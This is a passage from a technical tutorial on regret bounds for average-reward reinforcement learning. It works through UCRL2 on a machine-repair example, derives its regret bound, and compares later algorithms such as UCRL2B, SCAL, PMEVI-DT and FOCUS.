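Suppose that UCRL2 takes over the machine at t = 1,000 with δ = 0.05. The previous operator's records cover 200 repair attempts, 669 careful steps and 130 fast steps, and the estimates happen to be right. For repairs, the transition radius is √(14 × 2 × log(80,000) / 200), or about 1.26. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so 200 attempts have ruled out little. A working machine has the higher value, so the inner maximum moves half the radius, 0.63, of probability to "working", which raises the assumed success rate of a repair from 0.1 to 0.73.

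| Action | Tries | Estimated reward | Optimistic reward | Estimated chance of a change of state | Optimistic chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 669 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0 |
| fast | 130 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| repair | 200 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

In the optimistic MDP, a machine that runs fast earns the maximum reward and never breaks. Over successive rounds, the two states' value increments differ by 0.54, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. The tolerance is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, so the computation stops after four rounds. UCRL2 chooses to run the machine fast, a policy with an optimistic gain of 1 and a true gain of 0.45.

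The episode ends after 130 more fast steps or 200 more repair attempts, whichever comes first. A machine that always runs fast is broken half the time, so the count of fast steps will usually double first, after about 260 steps. By then the Bellman gaps add up to about 25 and the machine has broken down about 13 times. The same number of careful steps would have caused one or two breakdowns.

The radii would be larger if there were more than two states. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, note that the transition radius depends on the total number of states, even when an action can lead to only a few of them. If the machine were part of a plant with 100 states, the repair radius would be about seven times as large. The inner maximum could also assign probability to whichever of the 100 states had the highest value, even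 if no repair had ever led there. Bourel and colleagues say this causes unwanted exploration.

### Why the policy changes so rarely

Recomputing UCRL2's policy at every step would gain little, because the estimates barely change from one step to the next, and Auer and Ortner warn that frequent switching may be harmful. A new policy may need a start-up phase before it reaches the states in which it earns its reward. For example, an operator might run two nearly identical machines at opposite ends of a large site. Each step of work on one machine narrows its confidence intervals and lowers its optimistic value slightly below the other's. If the operator replanned at every step, they would walk across the site after each step of work.

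The doubling rule prevents this by making the learner keep each policy for longer as data accumulate. Jaksch and colleagues show that the number of episodes up to step T is at most SA log₂(8T/SA). For the machine, that means at most 83 policies in a million steps. UCRL2 replans more often than its predecessor, UCRL, which waited until one of its confidence intervals had halved, and that requires the number of visits to at least quadruple.

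The rule can also keep a bad policy running for a long time. An episode that starts at step one million can last almost another million steps, and only the visit counts can end it. Ten breakdowns in a row would affect the estimates at the next update but would not make it happen sooner.

### Why optimism explores, and what it leaves out

UCRL2 explores because it is optimistic, without a separate instruction to do so. As long as the true MDP is in the plausible set, the optimistic gain is at least g*, apart from the small tolerance of the computation. If the chosen policy earns about that much, it is close to optimal. If it earns less, some action it keeps taking must have a lower reward or worse transitions than in the optimistic MDP, and taking that action repeatedly corrects the error. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved a similar result for R-Max, whose policy always either is near-optimal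 or leads to efficient learning.

This works only for errors that data can disprove. Auer and Ortner note that a learner cannot tell an impossible transition from a very improbable one. If a machine could never be repaired, which a finite diameter rules out, the optimistic estimate of the repair success rate would stay above zero however many attempts failed.

The rule favors untried actions because their effects are unknown, without accounting for possible harm. For an action that the learner has never tried, the transition radius at step 1,000 would be about 18, far above the maximum possible distance of 2, so it excludes no transition probabilities. The algorithm therefore assumes that the action pays a reward of 1 and leads to the best state. The data are equally compatible with the action wrecking the machine, but the algorithm ignores that possibility because it plans with the most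 favorable model.

UCRL2 treats harm only as lost reward, and its optimism lowers its estimate of that loss. In the worked episode, the optimistic chance of a breakdown is zero. Even if a breakdown occurred in the optimistic MDP, it would reduce reward by only 0.74, compared with 5.45 on the real machine, because repairs in that MDP are quick and earn some reward. A designer could attach a large penalty to a harmful outcome, but the penalty would not deter the learner from actions it has not yet tried. The only way to rule out an action from the start is to remove it from the available actions, which requires knowing in advance that it is dangerous.

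In the machine example, the optimistic chance of a breakdown stays at zero until half the transition radius for fast falls below 0.1. If the estimates remain accurate, this takes about 10,000 fast steps, and UCRL2 chooses fast in every episode that starts before then. Those steps cause about 1,000 breakdowns, whereas 10,000 careful steps would cause about 100.

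## Deriving the UCRL2 regret bound

The main theorem about UCRL2 limits the total cost of such over-optimistic choices in any MDP with a finite diameter. It is Theorem 2 of Jaksch and colleagues: with probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for every T above 1,

regret after T steps ≤ 34 · D · S · √( A T log(T/δ) ).

The theorem bounds the realised regret of a single run. Its probability guarantee covers all values of T at once, so the number of steps does not have to be fixed in advance.

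The proof compares the gain UCRL2 computes for its policy at the start of an episode with the reward the policy then earns. With a perfect model, the two would agree on average. Regret therefore comes from estimation errors, which shrink like one over the square root of the number of samples, and from randomness in the rewards and transitions, most of which cancels out over a long run.

### Random rewards and failed confidence sets

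Rewards are random, so Jaksch and colleagues begin by replacing each one with its mean. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For T rewards between 0 and 1, the total falls short of the sum of the means by more than √(5/8 · T log(8T/δ)) with probability at most (δ/8T)^(5/4). Once this amount is set aside, the regret of episode k is

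R_k = Σ v_k(s, a) (g* − r(s, a)),

where v_k(s, a) is the number of times the learner takes action a in state s during the episode, and the sum runs over all states and actions.

Jaksch and colleagues treat the rewards as independent given the visit counts, but this is not strictly true, because the learner's choices depend on earlier rewards. An action tried only a few times, for instance, is likely to have given low rewards at the start. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) instead uses a martingale argument, which requires only that each deviation has mean zero given everything that happened before it. Hoeffding's inequality has a version for such sequences with the same constant, so this correction does not loosen the bound.

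In some episodes, the confidence set of plausible MDPs may fail to contain the true one. Each step of such an episode adds at most 1 to the regret. The doubling rule limits an episode that starts at step t to about t steps, so the episode adds at most about t. Failures in the first T^(1/4) steps therefore add at most 1 + 2 + … + T^(1/4), which is at most √T. The probability of a failure at step t is below δ/(15t⁶), so the probability of any failure after the first T^(1/4) steps is below δ/(12T^(5/4)). With probability at least 1 − δ/(12T^(5/4)), failed confidence sets add at most √T to the regret.

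### Replacing the unknown optimum

In the remaining episodes, the true MDP is in the plausible set. The learner doesn't know g*, but it has computed an optimistic gain g̃ for the policy it is about to follow. Because the search covered the true MDP and stopped within 1/√t_k of the best result, where t_k is the step at which the episode begins, g̃ is at least g* − 1/√t_k. Hence

R_k ≤ Σ v_k(s, a) (g̃ − r(s, a)) + Σ v_k(s, a) / √t_k.

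The unknown optimum has dropped out, and the task is now to limit how much the algorithm overestimates its own policy.

Extended value iteration provides an equation for g̃. When it stops, one more round would raise the value of every state by g̃, to within 1/√t_k. Writing u for the final values and r̃ and p̃ for the optimistic rewards and transition probabilities, this means that for the chosen action in each state

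g̃ − r̃(s, a) ≈ Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) u(s′) − u(s).

This is the Poisson equation from the first section, applied to the optimistic MDP. The overestimate for one step is therefore the sum of the reward error r̃ − r, the right-hand side of this equation, and the small tolerance.

### Why the diameter limits the computed values

An error in a transition probability matters only if the possible next states have different values. Jaksch and colleagues show that the largest value exceeds the smallest by at most D, using an argument like the one that bounded the bias span. If the value of state x were more than D below that of state y, the learner could do better from x by first travelling to y, which gives up at most D in reward on average, and then following the plan for y.

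The trip must be possible in the optimistic planner's model, and it is, because the true MDP is plausible and the planner may choose its transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2020) proves this by comparing travel times and showing that the expected trip can only become shorter if the planner shifts probability towards the destination.

The tighter limit on the bias span, g* × D, does not help here because the optimistic gain may be close to 1 even when g* is low. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process and Informativeness*, instead tighten this part by replacing the count of steps in the trip with the total reward missed, where a step that earns r misses 1 − r. The maximum expected hitting cost is the smallest expected total for travelling between the worst pair of states, and it can replace D throughout the proof.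 In the machine example, the hitting cost and the diameter are both 10 because repairs earn nothing. If every action earned 0.6, the hitting cost would be 4 and the diameter would still be 10.

### Estimation errors and luck in the transitions

Only differences between values matter, so the proof subtracts the midpoint between the largest and the smallest value. The shifted values, w, lie between −D/2 and D/2. Adding and subtracting the true transition probabilities p then splits the right-hand side of the equation into two parts:

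Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) w(s′) − w(s) = Σ [p̃(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] w(s′) + [ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) − w(s) ].

The sum with p̃ − p is the estimation error. Both distributions lie within one confidence radius of the observed frequencies, so they differ by at most two radii in total. The absolute value of w is at most D/2. By Hölder's inequality, which here just multiplies the total difference by the largest absolute value, the error is at most

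D √( 14 S log(2AT/δ) / max{1, N_k(s, a)} ),

where N_k(s, a) is the number of tries before the episode. This turns out to be the largest contribution to regret. The error in the rewards has a similar form, but without the factors D and √S.

The last bracket is the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current state. Most of its sum over an episode cancels. If we replaced the expected value with the value of the actual next state, the sum would telescope, like the biases in the regret identity, leaving only the last value minus the first, which is at most D.

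The remaining term at each step is the expected next value minus the actual one, which differ because transitions are random. Given the past, this difference has mean zero, and its size never exceeds D. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales, the sum of these differences over the whole run exceeds D√(5/2 · T log(8T/δ)) with probability at most (δ/8T)^(5/4).

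The cancellation stops at the end of each episode because the next episode uses new values, so each episode can add as much as D to the regret bound. If an algorithm replanned at every step, these additions could total DT, which would make the bound useless.

### What the doubling rule contributes

UCRL2 has few episodes because almost every episode ends when the count for some state-action pair has doubled. A count that has doubled K times is at least 2^K. The total number of doublings is greatest when the learner spreads its T steps evenly over the SA state-action pairs, and each count then doubles about log₂(T/SA) times. Allowing for first tries and rounding gives the bound of SA log₂(8T/SA) episodes quoted in the previous section.

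The rule also keeps the counts reasonably up to date. If the learner updated its estimates after every try, the errors over N tries of one action in one state would add up to a multiple of 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N, which is less than 2√N. UCRL2 instead uses the count from the start of the episode for every try within it, so some terms are larger, but their sum is still at most (√2 + 1)√N.

The proof is a short induction. Suppose the sum is at most c√N after N tries, and the next episode adds v tries, where v is at most N. The new sum is at most c√N + v/√N. Its square is

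c²N + 2cv + v²/N ≤ c²N + (2c + 1)v,

and this equals c²(N + v) if c² = 2c + 1. The positive solution is c = √2 + 1, or about 2.41. Updating only at the end of an episode therefore raises the bound by about a fifth.

The last step is to sum √N(s, a) over all states and actions. The counts add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, which gives √(SAT). The errors therefore add up to at most (√2 + 1)√(SAT) times the factors in front of them.

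### Putting the bound together

| Source of regret | Upper bound | Part of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| luck in the rewards | √(5/8 · T log(8T/δ)) | 0.8 |
| failed confidence sets | √T | 0.7 |
| luck in the transitions | D √(5/2 · T log(8T/δ)) | 1.6 |
| new values in each episode | D S A log₂(8T/SA) | 0.1 |
| errors in the transition estimates | (√2 + 1) D S √(14 A T log(2AT/δ)) | 12.8 |
| errors in the reward estimates | (√2 + 1) √(14 S A T log(2SAT/δ)) | 12.8 |
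| tolerance of the computation | 2 (√2 + 1) √(SAT) | 4.8 |

To get a single formula, Jaksch and colleagues bound every entry by a multiple of DS√(AT log(T/δ)). The coefficients add up to about 33.5, which they round up to 34. When T is too small for these simplifications, the theorem's bound exceeds T, so it holds trivially. The probability that the argument fails at a given T is at most δ/(4T^(5/4)), and these probabilities sum to less than δ over all T.

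The factor D comes from the range of the computed values. One factor of √S comes from the transition radius, which must cover errors in any of the 2^S sets of next states. The other √S, along with √A and √T, comes from spreading the T steps over all state-action pairs.

The same method works for tasks that restart after H steps. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives a bound of order √(H³S²AT), up to logarithmic factors, for a version of UCRL. Values in these tasks can differ by at most H, so H replaces D. The bound also gains a factor of √H because the learner keeps separate estimates for each of the H steps, which multiplies the number of counts by H.

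### Which steps lose the most

The reward errors account for more than a third of the constant, largely because the proof multiplies their term by D√S to simplify the formula. With a diameter of 10 and 100 states, this inflates the term about a hundredfold. The simplification affects only the constant, while the treatment of the transitions also affects the powers of D and S.

Hölder's inequality bounds the effect of every transition error by the worst case, in which the error moves probability from the least valuable states to the most valuable ones and their values differ by the full D. In the worked example at step 1,000, the optimistic success rate for a repair was 0.73 instead of 0.1, and the two states' computed values differed by 0.74, so the error was 0.63 × 0.74 = 0.47. The proof bounds this error by D times the radius, 10 × 1.26 = 12.6, about 27 times as much.

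Fruit and colleagues reduce this loss with UCRL2B, a variant of UCRL2 whose confidence intervals depend on the observed variance. These intervals are much narrower for an event that occurs 1% of the time than for one that occurs 50% of the time. Fruit and colleagues also bound the error for each possible next state separately, weighting it by how far that state's value is from the average next value. An action's error is then at most of order √(ΓV/N), where Γ, which replaces one factor of S, is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to, and V is the variance of the next state's value.

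They reduce the power of D by bounding the sum of these variances. Azuma–Hoeffding allows a jump of size D at every step, so the squared jumps could add up to D²T. But large drops must be rare, since the process needs time to recover from each one. In the optimistic MDP, the mean next value differs from the present value by g̃ − r̃, which has size at most 1. The variance of the next value is its mean square minus the square of its mean, so it exceeds the expected change in the squared value by at most about 2D. The changes in squared value largely cancel over a run, so the variances sum to order DT instead of D²T. For the careful policy on the machine, using the true biases, the variance averages about 0.5 per step, compared with D² = 100.

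Fruit and colleagues replace Azuma–Hoeffding with Freedman's inequality, which uses the actual variances. Their bound is of order √(DΓSAT) up to logarithmic factors, close to the lower bound of order √(DSAT) that holds for every algorithm. The bound has an additional term of order D²S²A, which is larger than the main term until T reaches about D³S³A/Γ. Bourel and colleagues, whose refinement uses a local diameter for each state, warn that such lower-order terms matter in practice.

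The bound is still somewhat loose because the proof assumes equal visits to all states. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) considers processes whose state moves up or down by one at a time, like the length of a queue, and finds that UCRL2's regret there is of order √(AT), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. A well-run queue is rarely long, so the many states representing long queues add little to the regret.

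### When the average regret becomes small

Theorem 2 also gives a number of steps after which the average regret per step is at most ε. Dividing the bound by T and requiring the result to be below ε gives

T > α log(T/δ), where α = 34² D²S²A/ε².

T appears on both sides, but T = 2α log(α/δ) is large enough, because x is always greater than 2 log x for positive x. Jaksch and colleagues state the result as Corollary 3: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average regret is at most ε for every

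T ≥ 4 · 34² · (D²S²A/ε²) · log(34DSA/(δε)).

Halving ε requires about four times as many steps. In the PAC bounds for E3 and R-Max, the number of steps grows like 1/ε³, so halving ε requires about eight times as many.

The corollary bounds the average regret per step over the whole run, including the early episodes. It doesn't guarantee that the policy in use at step T is within ε of optimal, because a learner with many good steps behind it can follow a bad policy for an episode and still keep its average regret below ε.

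### Bad episodes and logarithmic regret

Jaksch and colleagues also limit how much time UCRL2 spends on bad policies. They count an episode as ε-bad if its regret averages more than ε per step, and write L for the number of steps in such episodes up to step T. According to their Theorem 11, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

L ≤ 34² D²S²A log(T/δ) / ε².

By definition, the regret in these episodes is at least εL. Applying the proof of Theorem 2 to these episodes alone shows that their regret is at most 34DS√(LA log(T/δ)), which is Theorem 2's bound with L replacing the T outside the logarithm. Since εL grows faster than √L, the two bounds together limit L, and solving for L gives the theorem.

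The proof needs two adjustments. L is random, so Jaksch and colleagues use Freedman's inequality for the randomness in the transitions and allow for every possible value of L. Good episodes may also come between the bad ones, but this only helps, because it raises the counts and so makes the confidence radii smaller than if the bad episodes had been consecutive.

The bound on L grows with log T, so UCRL2 may keep having bad episodes forever, at ever longer intervals, as expected from the two-machine argument.

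Theorem 4 turns the limit on bad episodes into two bounds on regret. All steps outside ε-bad episodes together lose at most εT, so with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

regret after T steps ≤ 34² D²S²A log(T/δ) / ε + εT.

The best choice of ε for a known T gives twice the bound in Theorem 2. A fixed ε is more useful if there is a clear gap, η, between the optimal gain and the next-highest gain of any policy. On the machine, η is about 0.095.

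If UCRL2 follows a suboptimal policy for long enough, the average reward settles near that policy's gain, which is at least η below the optimum. The episode then loses more than η/2 per step in expectation, and Theorem 11 limits the time spent in such episodes. The doubling rule limits the number of episodes that are too short for the average to settle. Their total regret depends on how quickly each policy's average reward approaches its gain, but not on T. For the machine, it is about 2,000.

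Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to D²S²A log(T)/η when δ = 1/(3T). The printed theorem has a coefficient of 34² on this term, but the coefficient in the proof is 2 × 34², from Theorem 11 with ε = η/2. This difference doesn't change the growth rate.

The logarithmic bound is smaller than the bound in Theorem 2 only when T exceeds about 4 · 34² D²S²A log(T)/η². Corollary 3 gives the same number of steps, up to a logarithmic factor, for an average regret of η. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes three phases, in which regret grows first in proportion to T, then like √T, and finally like log T. For UCRL, the first phase lasts at most about D²ΓSA steps, ignoring logarithms.

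### Where the proof fails if the diameter is infinite

The proof uses the finite diameter only to limit the range of the computed values. If no policy leads from state x to state y, the trip in that argument is impossible, and the computed value of y can far exceed that of x. The theorem's bound is then infinite.

UCRL2 itself can also fail, for example when the machine has the third state from the first section, "new", which it leaves at the first step and never re-enters. After a single visit, there is still some plausible MDP in which a new machine stays new forever and earns 1 per step. No amount of data can reduce the optimistic probability of returning to "new" to zero, so every policy has an optimistic gain of 1. UCRL2 then chooses the policy that seems to lead back to "new" with the least lost reward. The optimistic probability of returning is larger for actions it has tried less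 often, so it keeps going back to the fast action. Fast steps remain a roughly constant share of the total, and regret grows in proportion to T.

*Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports this behaviour in simulations with three states, one of them bad and hard to reach. As that state became harder to reach, UCRL's regret after a fixed number of steps grew in proportion to the diameter, although the bias span stayed close to 1. Once the state was impossible to reach, regret grew in proportion to T. The paper's algorithm, SCAL, avoids this problem by taking an upper bound on the bias span as input, which rules out models where an unvisited state is worth too much.

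Jaksch and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no such input. The learner could assign probability zero to every transition it has never observed, and take its least-tried action between episodes in case it has missed a transition. They expect the same rates in the long run, but with a large additive constant for the time before the learner has seen every possible transition.

UCRL2's regret can still be bounded when the diameter is infinite if unreachable states cannot look better than reachable ones. Dai and Walter point out that their hitting cost can stay finite when the optimal policy earns the maximum reward at every step, and their version of the theorem then still applies. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) obtains a similar result for a learner that repeatedly travels to a goal. Its bound has the same form as Theorem 2, with D replaced by the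 longest expected trip to the goal.

In general, though, *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* proves that a learner without prior knowledge can achieve logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite only by accepting linear regret in some MDPs with finite diameter D. That linear regret would last for a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in D.

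## Lower bounds and the algorithms that reach them

UCRL2's regret bound is an upper limit, and it leaves open how much a better algorithm or a tighter proof could lower it. Theorem 5 of Jaksch and colleagues sets a limit that applies to every learner. If S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log S / log A and T is at least DSA, then some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D forces an expected regret of at least

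0.015 · √(DSAT).

### One better repair among many

The environment behind this bound resembles a machine that yields a reward of 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. It breaks with probability δ at each working step, whatever the operator does. The operator can choose among n repair methods, one of which succeeds with probability δ + ε and the rest with probability δ.

Without the better method, the machine works half the time and the gain is 1/2. Using the better method raises the gain by about ε/(4δ). To find it, the operator must compare success rates, and after m tries of a method the observed rate has a standard error of about √(δ/m). The operator therefore needs about δ/ε² tries of each method, or nδ/ε² in total. If T is smaller than that, the operator will usually miss the better method and lose about Tε/(4δ). Because a larger ε would be easier to detect and a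 smaller one would reduce the loss from missing the better method, the worst case is at about ε = √(nδ/T), where the loss is √(nT/δ)/4.

For example, suppose there are 100 repair methods, δ = 0.1 and a million steps. The proof uses an ε one fifth as large as the formula above, so the better method succeeds 10.06% of the time and the others 10%. It takes about 225,000 tries of a method for the standard error to shrink to the size of that difference. But the machine is broken for only about 500,000 steps, which allows 5,000 tries of each method. An operator who never finds the better method loses about 1,600 in total reward.

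Jaksch and colleagues set δ = 4/D and spread the methods over S/2 copies of this machine, only one of which has the better method. Extra actions link the broken states in a tree, so that the learner can move between copies while the diameter stays within D. This gives n ≈ SA/4 methods, and √(nT/δ) becomes a multiple of √(DSAT). For the calculation they merge all the broken states, which only makes the task easier. (The last line of the proof gives 0.015 · √(nT/δ), which is about 0.004 · √(DSAT), so the constant in the printed theorem is about four times too large. The growth rate is unaffected.)

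The hard environment depends on T, because ε shrinks as T grows, so the bound is compatible with the logarithmic regret that UCRL2 eventually has in any fixed environment with a finite diameter. The merged machine is ergodic in the strict sense, since it breaks and recovers under every policy. Ergodicity alone therefore cannot bring worst-case regret below order √T.

The bias span can replace the diameter in the lower bound. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) note that the two differ only by a constant factor in these hard environments. So no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(span · SAT) in general.

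### Narrower confidence sets

UCRL2's bound of order DS√(AT) exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS), ignoring constants and logarithms. UCRL2 may therefore need DS times as many steps as the lower bound implies to reach a given average regret. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound had the right powers of D and S, and later algorithms confirmed this.

One approach was to make the confidence sets depend on the observed variance, as UCRL2B does. Suppose the workshop's records at step 100,000 include 66,900 careful steps, a hundred times as many as in the worked episode. UCRL2 still considers any breakdown chance between 0 and about 0.05 plausible. In UCRL2B, by Fruit and colleagues, the margin of error for a transition with observed frequency p̂ after N tries is

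2√( p̂(1 − p̂) L / N ) + 6L/N, where L = log(6SAN/δ) and δ is again the confidence parameter.

With the same records, this puts the chance of a breakdown between 0.005 and 0.015. UCRL2B uses such sets to obtain the bound of order √(DΓSAT) from the last section. Here Γ is the largest number of possible next states.

KL-UCRL, which Filippi, Cappé and Garivier introduced in 2010, obtains a similar effect by measuring the distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which constrains the probabilities of rare events more tightly. Talebi and Maillard showed in 2018 that its regret is of order √(ST ΣV) + D√T, where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and V is the variance of the optimal bias at the next state. Boone and Zhang give its worst-case regret as S√(DAT), while Zamir and colleagues give DS√(AT). The second figure follows from Talebi and Maillard's formula, since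 a single variance can be of order D². UCRL3, by Bourel and colleagues, combines variance-based sets with local diameters, and a later section covers its experiments. According to Boone and Zhang, none of this work got below S√(DAT), which is a factor of √S above the lower bound.

### Span in place of diameter

Other bounds replace D with the bias span, which can be much smaller. Bartlett and Tewari's REGAL (2009) has regret of order span · S√(AT), but the algorithm needs an upper bound on the span as input. Without one, it can try successively larger guesses, which multiplies the regret bound by √S.

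Jaksch and colleagues explain why the bias span is hard to use without a known upper bound on it. The true diameter limits the range of values in the optimistic MDP, but no comparable argument links the true bias span to that of the optimistic MDP. With a known upper bound, the planner can reject any model whose span exceeds it.

REGAL's optimisation problem is too hard to solve in practice. SCAL, from 2018, achieves the same bound with an efficient method called span clipping. After each round of value iteration, it caps every state's value at H above the lowest, where H is the known limit on the spread of values. In the machine example, with H set to 5.45, the estimated value of a working machine could never exceed that of a broken one by more than 5.45, however uncertain the transition estimates were.

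### Estimating differences in bias

Clipping limits the error in the values, but the bounds for REGAL and SCAL still contain a factor of S. A √S part of this factor comes from using confidence sets that account for errors in the estimated probabilities in every direction at once. The proof for UCRL2 needs such sets because the computed values depend on the same data as the estimated probabilities, so errors in the two could reinforce each other.

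With values fixed in advance, there would be no such problem. The estimate of the next state's mean value would be an ordinary average of n observations, with an error of about √(V/n), no matter how many states there were. The optimal bias h is fixed in advance, although the learner does not know it. One can therefore split the error for computed values u into two parts:

Σ (p̂ − p) u = Σ (p̂ − p) h + Σ (p̂ − p)(u − h).

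The first part can be bounded without a factor of √S. The second is a product of two errors. If u approaches h, both errors shrink as data accumulate, so the second part's total over a run grows more slowly than √T.

Zhang and Ji's EBF (2019) was the first algorithm to reach order √(span · SAT). It kept u close to h by using estimates of bias differences, which come from the learner's trips between states. For example, a careful operator's machine runs for 100 steps on average between a repair and the next breakdown. At 0.6 per step it earns 60, which is 5.45 more than the benchmark of 54.55. The repair then takes ten steps and earns 5.45 less than its benchmark. Each trip therefore gives a noisy measurement of the same bias difference, with opposite signs in the two directions.

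EBF showed that the lower bound is attainable in principle, but it is not usable in practice. It requires the span as an input, and no efficient method can compute the restriction it places on its confidence set.

### Projection and mitigation in PMEVI-DT

Boone and Zhang solved both problems with PMEVI-DT, the first tractable algorithm to match the lower bound without knowing the span. The name stands for projected mitigated extended value iteration with the doubling trick, which is UCRL2's rule for ending episodes. The algorithm keeps UCRL2's overall plan but changes the computation at the start of each episode.

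PMEVI-DT first estimates the bias difference between every pair of states, with a margin of error for each estimate. The margin shrinks with the number of trips between the two states and grows with the learner's regret, because playing badly between the states makes the estimate misleading. The printed formula gives the estimate the wrong sign, for the same reason as in the regret identity discussed earlier, and here an implementer would have to correct it. The algorithm also assumes that the span is at most T^(1/5), which is true once T is large enough.

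These limits define a region of plausible bias functions. After each round of value iteration, the algorithm projects the computed values into this region by replacing them with the largest values that satisfy all the limits and do not exceed the originals. Finding these values is a linear programming problem.

Mitigation limits how much the planner can gain by choosing favourable transition probabilities. PMEVI-DT uses a confidence set, as UCRL2 does, and also caps the expected value of the next state at the estimate from the observed frequencies plus a variance-based margin. The margin is large enough to cover the error for the optimal bias h, so the cap preserves optimism. Computing the largest variance over the region is intractable, so Boone and Zhang use an upper bound that is easy to compute.

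Their theorem says that if the span is at most c and T is at least c⁵, then regret is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

√(cSAT) + c · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · T^(9/20).

The exponent 9/20 is the sum of 1/5, which comes from the cap on the span, and 1/4, which comes from the accuracy of the bias estimates. That accuracy depends on the square root of a regret of order √T.

### When the optimal rate takes effect

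The second term grows only slightly more slowly than the first, since 9/20 is close to 1/2. The first term is larger only when T^(1/20) exceeds √c · S²A, or equivalently when T exceeds c¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰. Zamir and colleagues call this threshold the burn-in cost, the number of steps after which a bound is of order √(span · SAT).

The machine has a span of 5.45, two states and two actions, so PMEVI-DT's burn-in is about 3 × 10²⁵ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. At a billion steps per second, that would take more than 800 million years. This figure comes from an upper bound, so the algorithm may well reach the optimal rate sooner. But its bias estimates do stay imprecise for a long time. After a million steps of nearly perfect operation, the formula would still give a margin of about 5 on a bias difference of 5.45.

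Boone and Zhang's experiments are consistent with this. On RiverSwim, a small but hard-to-learn standard test environment, projection and mitigation made almost no difference when the learner had no prior information about the bias. Most of the regret arose early, when the bias region was too large to rule anything out. When they gave the algorithm correct lower limits on the bias differences between neighbouring states, the early regret fell sharply.

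### FOCUS

Zamir and colleagues reduced the burn-in with an algorithm called FOCUS (Fully Optimizing Clipped UCB Solver). It estimates the value of each action from the observed frequencies and adds a bonus for uncertainty to get an upper confidence bound (UCB). It does not estimate bias differences or search over plausible MDPs.

FOCUS works with discounted rewards, but chooses a discount factor so close to one that the difference hardly matters. For any γ, the average-reward regret is at most

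(1 − γ) · span(V) · T + (regret in the discounted problem),

where V is the optimal discounted value function, whose span is at most twice the bias span. The discounted regret compares each reward with the best discounted value available from the state that the learner is actually in. With γ = 1 − 1/T, the first term is at most twice the bias span, or 10.9 on the machine.

Whenever the number of tries of some action in some state reaches a power of two, FOCUS recomputes all its estimates by repeating the update

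Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ [ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) + b(s, a) ].

V̂(s) is the highest Q-value in state s, clipped as in SCAL so that no state's value exceeds the lowest by more than H. The bonus b(s, a) is the larger of 4√(σ²U/N) and 32HU/N, where σ² is the variance of V̂ at the next state under the observed frequencies and U is log(9S²AT/δ). This Bernstein bonus is small when an action's possible next states have similar values. Unlike UCRL2, FOCUS takes the rewards r(s, a) as given.

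Earlier algorithms of this type made only one such update per step of interaction. Each update multiplies any initial overestimate by γ, so if γ is 1 − 1/T, about 37% of the overestimate remains after all T steps. FOCUS repeats the update until the values have practically converged. This removes the initial overestimate, so the remaining optimism reflects only the uncertainty in the data.

If H is at least twice the bias span, regret is with high probability of order

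√(Var · SA) + ΓHSA,

up to logarithms, where Var is the sum over the run of the variances of V at the next state. In a deterministic MDP, Var is zero, and regret hardly depends on T. In the worst case, Var is of order span · T, which gives the minimax rate. The machine falls between these extremes. Its variance of about 0.5 per step under the careful policy makes the leading term less than a third of its worst-case value.

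If the learner knows the span, it can set H to twice that value, which makes the additional term at most of order span · S²A and the burn-in span · S³A. Otherwise, it can set H = √(T/(S³A)), which exceeds any fixed span once T is large enough. The additional term and the burn-in are then both of order span² · S³A.

The table compares the algorithms, leaving out constants and logarithms. A dash means that the bound never reaches order √(span · SAT) in general.

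| Algorithm | Leading term of regret | Needs the span | Tractable | Burn-in on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | yes | – |
| KL-UCRL | √(ST ΣV) + D√T | no | yes | – |
| UCRL2B | √(DΓSAT) | no | yes | – |
| REGAL | span · S√(AT) | yes | no | – |
| SCAL | span · S√(AT) | yes | yes | – |
| EBF | √(span · SAT) | yes | no | 2 × 10⁷ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span · SAT) | no | yes | 3 × 10²⁵ |
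| FOCUS, span known | √(Var · SA) | yes | yes | 90 |
| FOCUS, span unknown | √(span · SAT) | no | yes | 480 |

The last two figures omit large constants, so they look better than they are. A fast step has a Bellman gap of 0.191. In a run of a million steps with δ = 0.05 and H = 10.9, the bonus for going fast stays above that gap until the operator has gone fast about 39,000 times.

Some burn-in is unavoidable even for a learner that knows the span. Zamir and colleagues construct environments in which only one action, in one of many states, can lead to the sole source of reward, and it does so with probability 2/D. Any learner has an expected regret of at least T/4 in at least one of these environments for every T up to DSA/32. No algorithm's regret bound can therefore have an additional term below order span · SA. FOCUS is within a factor of S of this limit when it knows the span, and Zamir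 and colleagues conjecture that this factor is an artefact of current methods.

### The price of not knowing the span

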